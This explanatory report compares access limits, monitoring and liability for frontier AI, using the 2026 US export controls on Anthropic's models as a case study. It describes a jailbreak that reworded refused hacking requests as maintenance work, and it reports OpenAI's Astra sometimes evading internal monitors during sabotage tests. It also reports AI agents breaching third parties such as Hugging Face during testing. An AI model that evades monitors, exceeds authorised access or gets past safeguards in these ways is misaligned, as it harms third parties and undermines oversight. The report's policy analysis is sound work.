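# Monitoring and liability rules as alternatives to hard access limits on frontier AI

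## What are access limits, monitoring rules and liability rules?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Some of their skills are dangerous in the wrong hands, and governments and developers have three main ways of dealing with that. A hard access limit acts before use, by settling who may use a model at all. Monitoring acts during use: someone watches what the model can do and what people do with it, and steps in if something looks wrong. Liability acts after harm, when a court orders whoever was responsible to pay. (In a sense liability also works in advance, since a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.)

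Software security is the easiest place to see all three at work. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. By September OpenAI had a model with similar skills, Astra. In one test described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra built an attack that started when a browser opened a file, broke out of the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.

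A model like this could help a hospital find and close security holes in its own network, or help a criminal find the same holes and get in.

### Deciding who may use a model

A hard access limit stops some or all people from using a model, whatever they intend to do with it. The strictest kind is a ban, which stops everyone from using the model.

Licensing is a requirement to get official permission before developing or releasing a model. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes its templates from the American agencies that approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. If AI were licensed like medicines, a developer would deal with the regulator at each stage, which should leave fewer surprises after approval. Before development began, the developer would also have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model will be safe enough to release. The United States has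 no such system for AI. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine some models for up to 30 days before release, but it expressly creates no licensing requirement, as the law firm HSF Kramer notes in *License to Model* (2026).

An export control restricts what a company may supply to foreigners, so access depends on a user's nationality. Governments have long applied such controls to chips and computing hardware. The United States first applied them to frontier models in June 2026, when it restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days.

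Under vetted access, only approved people or organisations may use a model. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In October 2026 it opened a wider scheme with three tiers of access, for which security teams can apply. Its later model Claude Mythos 5.2 is also open only to vetted organisations. OpenAI's approach is less strict. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, but *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a scheme in which security workers who prove their identity and purpose meet fewer refusals when they ask for help with defensive work. This limits access to some of the model's abilities rather than to the model itself.

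Governments impose bans, licences and export controls, but either a government or a developer can impose vetted access. A government's limit has the force of law and can bind every developer, whereas a developer can loosen its own limit at any time, and a competitor with a similar model may never adopt one. Developers' limits also give private companies considerable power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies helping to decide which defenders get the strongest tools. The security think tank RUSI, in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access and asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. In practice the two kinds of limit can be hard to tell apart. For example, HSF Kramer cites press reports that the Trump administration asked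 OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

### Where the model runs

Most people use frontier models over the internet. A model offered this way, called a served model, runs on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud company, and users send it requests and get answers back. The developer can keep records, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. Withdrawal can be fast. When the US Commerce Department imposed its export control, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the two models off for every customer.

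An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Once people have copies on their own machines, the developer cannot see what they ask or take the copies back. In *The Shift*, the security company Recorded Future gives the example of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that people can run without central monitoring of its use. Several of the tools in this section therefore assume a model that users reach through a provider's servers. That limitation would matter less if open-weight models were far behind, but RUSI judged in mid-2026 that the gap had narrowed sharply. It judged that some open releases were approaching frontier systems in tests of hacking skill, though closed models were still the most skilled at exploiting flaws.

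### Watching models and their users

Monitoring means watching how a model behaves and how people use it, in order to detect danger or misuse.

Developers can test a model's abilities before release. A model meets OpenAI's written threshold for "Critical" hacking ability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. Part of the evidence came from a test on 20 recent serious flaws in V8, the program that runs code inside the Chrome browser. While working on them, Astra found and used two other flaws that nobody had reported.

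Developers can also monitor users. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, its general-release model with the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, so that staff can study attempts to get round its safeguards. The company admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this has real downsides for its relationship with customers. OpenAI reviews conversations together for accounts it considers high-risk, because an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent.

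Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model before or without releasing it, can also do damage, even with no customer involved. In 2026, AI agents working through a hacking test called ExploitGym compromised a third party's systems, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten security. OpenAI now monitors the full record of what models like Astra do in-house, including their written reasoning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

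If only the developer sees the results of monitoring, outsiders have to take its word for them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue for a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information about their safety practices and independent parties check it. They cite tobacco companies, which distorted the public's understanding of smoking despite the evidence. In an audit, an outside body checks whether a developer does what it says or what the law requires. Incident reporting rules require someone to disclose a harm or near miss to an authority within a set time. Whistleblower rules protect employees who give information to regulators or the public.

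Governments can also examine models directly. The European Union's AI Act, a published statute, lets the AI Office demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, with outside experts if it wishes. The American executive order also lets officials see models early, but RUSI points out that the threshold for which models it covers is classified.

### Classifiers and jailbreaks

Monitoring does little good unless someone can act on what it finds, and a person reading logs is too slow to stop a request that takes seconds. Developers of served models therefore use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass and block the ones that look dangerous. Unlike an access limit, which restricts who can use a model, a classifier restricts what people can use it for, so the same person may get help with a spreadsheet but be refused help with an attack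 program.

Finding a flaw to fix it looks a lot like finding one to exploit it. Anthropic therefore uses what *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin", setting its classifiers to block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more honest programmers. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it sends blocked requests to a less capable model.

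A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks vary widely in severity. Anthropic calls one minor if it only reaches into the safety margin and gets the model to do something that was probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic has begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it.

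Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it uses several layers of defence and hopes that an attacker who gets past one will meet another. One layer is training the model to refuse. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to catch.

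### Making someone pay

Liability comes from tort law, under which people who suffer harm can recover money from whoever wrongfully caused it. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal crash. To win, the injured side must show that the driver owed them a duty of care, that the driver broke it, that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury directly enough. Courts ask fairly narrow questions about care. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil notes in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that if someone in an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk,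 texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done.

Strict liability is liability for harm even where the person who caused it took reasonable care. A farmer burns off dry straw and takes every sensible precaution, but the wind picks up and the fire spreads to a neighbour's land. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* uses this example and supposes that such fires escape about one time in ten however careful the farmer is. If strict liability applies, the farmer pays. Negligence is the usual rule, but American law applies strict liability to sellers of defective products, to owners of wild animals, and to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are not in common use and carry a highly significant risk even when everyone is careful. The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the use of explosives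 as a typical case for strict liability.

A successful claimant normally receives compensation for the loss. A court may also award punitive damages, an extra payment meant to punish or deter especially bad conduct.

Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a served model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and patients are harmed. They could sue the criminal if they could identify him or her. To win a negligence case against the developer, they would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by skipping tests or ignoring warnings about that jailbreak. The developer would probably reply that the criminal caused the harm. A hospital that had lost only revenue would have a harder case, because American courts are generally less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses. Under strict liability, the patients would no longer have to prove a lack of reasonable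 care, but the developer could still dispute causation. They would also have to persuade a court that strict liability applies to AI models, and the "not in common use" test is awkward to apply to a product with hundreds of millions of users, even if only a handful of companies can build one.

### The case for each side

The choice between liability and rules that apply in advance is much older than AI. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) argues that it depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run.

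People who prefer monitoring and liability object that a hard limit shuts out legitimate users, such as hospitals, as well as criminals. They also doubt that anyone can write the right rules in advance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably predict harms that appear only once people are using a system. Weil adds that strict rules set in advance require broad agreement about how dangerous AI is, which does not exist. Liability does not require it, because what a company pays depends on the harm that actually occurs. Liability also gives a company a reason to make its product safer for as long as it sells it, whereas a company has little reason to do so once it has won approval.

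People who prefer hard limits worry mostly about harm that money cannot repair. A developer may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award, and so less deterred by them. Monitoring may catch an attack too late or miss it, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that existing oversight systems developed within individual countries, around slower technologies whose damage people could mostly undo. It calls for licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions in law for the most powerful systems, because a developer can abandon a voluntary arrangement when it matters most. The argument for acting early is even simpler for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

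## What happened when the US government restricted access to frontier models in 2026?

Anthropic itself imposed the year's first restriction. On 7 April, it opened Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, roughly 50 of them, and offered them up to $100 million of free usage, mostly so that they could search their own software for flaws. It had no plans for a general release. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to developers who cared less about safety, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

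According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction. One of them was an Anthropic contractor, and Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's online location from leaked details of the company's past practices. They were still using it two weeks later, though apparently not for cyberattacks.

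In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, and the White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint." Five weeks later the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it described as close collaboration with the government and others. The original partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually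 need tools this strong.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed his executive order on the same day as that expansion. Less than two weeks earlier, he had declined to sign a version that gave the government 90 days with a new model. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change in the signed order was that it cut this period to 30 days.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking skill to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer that gives the government early access can work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

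No developer has to take part. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, stresses that the government cannot veto a launch and that developers still choose their release dates. Davis Wright Tremaine was less sure how voluntary this would feel, and said officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions.

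The clause on licensing is also narrow. It provides only that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance. A later clause expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release a model with Mythos-level hacking skills to the public. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to solve this problem. Anthropic, outside testers and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards and had not found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the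 company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatening criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American law can treat giving someone controlled technology as an export even if it never leaves the country. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality.

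Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of a product reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department often sends chip companies similar private letters about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world. It was also the first known use of export controls to withdraw AI software from the public, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models*.

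In a letter on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo asked what the factual basis for the decision was and whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice procedure in the 2018 statute. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that none was required to (S&P Global, 2026).

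### The argument over the jailbreak

The episode began when researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They took a kind of request that the model refused and reworded it as ordinary maintenance work. The model then identified flaws in the software they gave it and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the findings in a call to the White House. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the call and worries about Chinese access to Mythos sent the administration into a panic.

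The government's version of events comes mostly from unnamed officials. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they say Anthropic dismissed their concerns even though they had told the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. They also say Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

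Anthropic's main defence was that the technique revealed no unusual capability. It gave the same material to weaker models, including some from other companies, and many of them found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the one demonstration of an exploit. If those results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from another model. Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

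Before the directive, Anthropic had asked Katie Moussouris to assess Amazon's report. Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security, created the Pentagon's first programme for rewarding people who report software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used software whose flaws were publicly known or planted for the test, and needed several manual steps to turn the model's answers into working test scripts. She considers this legitimate defensive work and thinks that training the ability out of a model would make it worse at repairing software.

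A reasonable reply, made by Jeremy Kahn (2026) in Fortune, is that the model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, so an attacker could use the same method to look for weaknesses in other people's code. But Kahn adds that the technique did not unlock the skill that made Mythos notable, which was linking several flaws into a complete attack without human help.

Many security professionals sided with Moussouris. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June. They argued that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking them away from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were only months behind. The signatures are better evidence about the policy than about the jailbreak because, as Moussouris noted,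 her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report.

All the detailed public technical evidence comes from Anthropic or an expert it chose, which is a reason for some caution. But the claims are specific, and anyone with Amazon's report could check them by running the same prompts on other models. The government has published nothing comparable to support its much larger claim about full hacking abilities.

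Officials did have one good reason to worry. If a fairly simple rewording got past the safeguards within days of launch, something worse might have followed, and they had to decide before they could find out. This seems a better argument for a short pause and urgent testing than for an open-ended ban with no stated reasons. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a transparent process set out in law.

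### GPT-5.6 and the permission nobody needed

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. He let organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence, but Fable 5 stayed offline. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the approved organisations as major American companies and government agencies.

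OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, but only to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the government had approved each company. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected them to vet individual customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the limit as a government request and mentions no legal order. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks, but objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the long-term default.

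OpenAI did not think GPT-5.6 belonged in its most dangerous category. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found bugs and some of the components needed for an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. The company had also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. This weakens the theory that the June directive was only a way to punish Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon in February over military uses of its models.

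Government testers then examined GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer their questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. When Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed, a White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

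As a description of the executive order, this is correct. It fits less well with the rest of the month, when one department had required a licence for two models and officials had approved the customers for a third. OpenAI had just seen a competitor's flagship product become unavailable on a Friday evening, so treating the government's request as optional would have been risky. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had supported the executive order with reservations, but in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* he calls the resulting system of case-by-case decisions "maximally terrible". He also points out that it delays releases without slowing development. OpenAI could keep building its next model while the public waited for GPT-5.6.

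### What replaced the ban

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The terms come from Anthropic's own announcement and from a letter by Lutnick, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarises:

- Anthropic added a stricter classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.
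- Anthropic will give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- Anthropic must look for security risks and deal with them, and must report malicious activity to the government. It has also promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and to show them its reports on misuse before it publishes them.
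- Anthropic will cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

Access to Mythos 5 still required vetting and was at first open only to American organisations. For Fable 5, monitoring and reporting had replaced the hard access limit, but the government kept the option of reimposing it. That threat helps enforce the monitoring and reporting commitments, although it depends on one department's judgement rather than on published criteria.

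The 99% figure applies to a single technique, so it is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would handle a new one. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were also that strong, the case for the ban looks even weaker.

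Moussouris criticised the settlement, arguing in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that some of the ban's harm continued after it was lifted. She says routine coding and debugging make up much of a defender's day, so the stricter classifier pushes security teams onto a weaker model for the work they do most. She adds that the organisations that need help most will rarely qualify for Mythos 5. She also expects other American developers to make their own safeguards oversensitive to avoid the same treatment.

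Liability played almost no part in the restrictions. The civil penalties in Lutnick's letter would have punished Anthropic for breaking export rules, not compensated victims. The executive order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but that is criminal law aimed at attackers. The reported terms do not cover damages or insurance. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result, so there was no obvious victim to bring a claim, and a government relying on liability alone would have had to wait until someone was harmed.

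### The August framework

The executive order had given officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing scheme. On 4 August they reviewed a draft in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the scheme and that only participating companies would learn the details.

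Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There is some reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. But that reasoning does not seem to apply to the procedure, such as who makes a decision, how long it takes and what happens if a developer disagrees. With everything secret, the public cannot tell whether a model did well, did badly or was never tested. The framework also leaves out open-weight models. A White House accord followed in September.

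### Did the restrictions reduce harm?

Nobody knows how many attacks, if any, the restrictions prevented. The events of June do not allow a clean comparison with what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online. The model was public for three days, offline for 18, and then public again with a different classifier. Attackers could also use other models throughout.

The best available evidence on misuse is Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from hacking and fraud to weapons development. Apart from one case of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model, the attackers used Anthropic's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos-class models. They included a Russia-linked group that targeted more than 20 government, intelligence,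 diplomatic and defence organisations, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

Two months after Fable 5's relaunch, Anthropic had found no hacking campaign that used it, which is mildly reassuring. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish and could only describe misuse it had noticed, and Martin observes that the company gives no figures for the overall scale. There are also at least two possible explanations: the safeguards may have stopped attackers from using Fable 5, or attackers may have found the weaker models good enough and never tried very hard to use it. Neither explanation suggests that the 18-day ban helped much. Still, people who favour hard limits worry mainly about a rare and very large attack, and two months without a known campaign is weak evidence about that risk.

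The evidence that the ban did harm is also weak. Stamos and Moussouris argued that it weakened American defences, but nobody has counted the flaws that went unrepaired because of it. If, as they argued, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, defenders could switch to those models just as attackers could. Anthropic said that the directive did not affect its other models, which would include Mythos Preview, so partners who already had that model should have been able to keep using it. The clearest losses were probably to customers around the world who used Fable 5 for work unrelated to security. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

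The restrictions also did nothing about developers' own agents. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents.

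## When does liability prevent harm better than a prior restriction?

When OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, some of the cost fell on a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity to people who had no part in the decision to do it. Harmful externalities lead to too little safety, because the developer pays for every precaution while other people get much of the benefit.

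Customers have some protection, since they can take their business elsewhere. As Weil points out, third parties have no such leverage.

In principle, third parties could pay for safety themselves. In an example from Shavell, a factory's pollution does $1,000 of damage that a $100 smoke scrubber would prevent. Even if no law restrains the factory, a neighbour could offer it, say, $500 to install the scrubber, and both would be better off. The Coase theorem holds that people will bargain their way to an efficient result like this if nothing prevents a deal. Usually something does, because there may be too many victims to organise, or they may not know that they are at risk or who will harm them. For example, a patient whose hospital will suffer a cyberattack next year cannot negotiate today with the developer of the model the attacker will use.

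Bargaining cannot solve this problem, but the law can either forbid the risky act unless someone with authority agrees to it, or allow the act and make those responsible pay for the damage.

### Forbidding an act or putting a price on it

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) is the classic account of this choice. A property rule forbids anyone to take what is yours without your consent, so you can name your price or refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it without asking, but must then pay an amount set by a court or another public body. An inalienability rule forbids the sale even when both buyer and seller agree, as with the ban on selling oneself into slavery.

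"Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" shows why the law needs liability rules with the example of a town that wants to turn 1,000 privately owned plots into a park. Each owner values their plot at $8,000, or $8 million in total, and 100,000 townspeople would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million, so the sale should go ahead. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, hoping to capture the surplus, the total price rises above $10 million and the town can't buy the land. If the state can set the price, owners can't block the park by holding out.

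Accidents raise the same difficulty in a worse form. If everyone had an absolute right not to suffer accidental injury, drivers would have to buy permission in advance from every pedestrian they might hit. Negotiating with them all would cost so much that people would give up many worthwhile activities. So the law mostly lets people drive and makes them pay for the injuries they cause.

Official prices can be wrong. An owner with a sentimental attachment to a plot may get too little for it. Calabresi and Melamed also argue that barring an act makes more sense than pricing it when the harm so clearly exceeds the benefit that nobody would pay the right price, since working out the price would then be wasteful, or when nobody can value the harm in money in a way that others would accept.

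A hard access limit on a frontier model is close to a property rule, except that an official gives or withholds consent on behalf of the people at risk. This avoids negotiating with millions of potential victims. But the official neither suffers the harm nor enjoys the benefits of the model, so the decision may not match what those people would have wanted. A developer also cannot pay compensation instead of getting consent. Anthropic would still have needed a licence to serve foreign users in June 2026, however much money it had set aside for victims.

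### Shavell's four considerations

Liability works well under ideal conditions. A company under strict liability pays for both its precautions and the accidents it causes, so it has a reason to keep spending on safety until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. The court only has to measure the damage, and does not need to know how likely the accident was or what the precautions cost.

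Negligence can produce the same level of care as strict liability, but the court must also work out how much care was appropriate and how much the company took. In Shavell's analysis, a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it engages in the activity too much. He argues that it also has too little incentive to do other things that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development. A developer that followed every accepted safety practice would have little reason, under negligence, to serve fewer users or invent better practices.

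Liability and regulation rarely operate under ideal conditions, and Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* describes four ways in which either can fall short. For a frontier developer, some of these favor liability and others favor regulation.

Liability leaves safety decisions to whoever runs the activity, which makes sense if that person knows the most about its risks. No safety agency could know how likely a particular tree is to hit the garage next door. Regulators do better when the relevant facts are easy to obtain, such as how to pasteurise milk, or require expertise that an ordinary business lacks, such as how a chemical causes cancer.

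Frontier developers know far more than anyone else about their own models, safeguards and users. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the likely gap in information and technical skill between developers and regulators as a reason to value liability. But governments know some things that developers do not, such as what their intelligence agencies have learned about foreign hackers. And both sides may be guessing about harms that no model has yet caused.

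**Ability to pay.** Once the potential damage exceeds a company's assets, the company is judgment-proof, and any further damage costs it nothing. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) lists hotel fires, collapsing dams and nuclear accidents as cases where this matters. A large AI developer could probably pay for a breach at one company, but it could not pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider such a large bill unfair. Compulsory insurance might help, but it would have to cover losses on the same scale.

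Liability prevents less harm when the party responsible is likely to escape a lawsuit. Victims may not sue if they cannot trace the harm, if it appears years later, or if each loses too little to bother. A person whose bank password is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, the victim was a single company and OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible.

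If a company pays for only a fraction *q* of the harms it causes, courts can apply the textbook remedy of multiplying damages by 1/*q*. With a 40% chance of having to pay, the company would owe two and a half times the harm when held liable, so on average it would pay for the full harm. But this makes the previous problem worse, because the damages for a $10 billion disaster would rise to $25 billion.

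Liability can cost less to run than regulation because courts get involved only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator must check companies whether or not anything goes wrong. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Liability's cost advantage is probably smaller than usual for frontier AI, because only a handful of companies need checking, while a widespread incident could produce thousands of claims in dozens of states. Liability is also slow, since years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment.

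On these four considerations, liability suits accidents like the Hugging Face breach, where the victim knows who did it and the developer can pay. It suits a mass-casualty attack by an unidentified criminal much less well. The considerations also assume that a company responds sensibly to the risk of a large bill, and it may not. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds two further distortions in the frontier AI industry: a race for market share and overconfidence, which is common in young industries full of start-ups. (Trout works at an AI underwriting company and argues for a carefully designed insurance mandate.)

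### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and spending $50 million on better safeguards would cut that chance to 1%. Expected harm, the probability multiplied by the damage, would fall from $200 million to $100 million. The developer should buy the safeguards, because society would gain $100 million for $50 million.

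Whether it does so depends on what it expects to pay under strict liability:

- A developer that would certainly pay in full saves $100 million in expected damages and buys the safeguards.
- A developer worth $2 billion can lose only $2 billion. Cutting the risk by one percentage point saves it $20 million, so it does not buy them.
- A developer rich enough to pay, but with only a 40% chance that a court holds it liable, saves $40 million. It does not buy them either.

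A developer with both limited assets and a chance of escaping liability would save just $8 million. In Shavell's formula, a company acts as if the harm were only *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that it faces a successful claim and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm *h* and the company's assets *y*. For the safeguards to be worth $50 million to the developer, that figure has to reach $5 billion. A developer that was sure to be held liable would need at least $5 billion in assets, and one with ample assets would need to face at least a 50% chance of liability.

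If a regulator required the safeguards, the developer's wealth and its chances in court would not matter. But the regulator would have to know how well the safeguards work. If they cut the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, they would prevent $10 million of expected harm, which is $40 million less than they cost. Without the rule, a developer that knew this and expected to pay for all the harm it caused would rightly choose not to adopt them.

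Now suppose the developer has bought the safeguards, and officials are considering a delay that would cost $300 million and remove the remaining 1% risk. If the potential harm is $10 billion, the delay prevents only $100 million of expected harm, a third of its cost. The delay is worth its cost only if the potential harm exceeds $30 billion, since 1% of that is $300 million.

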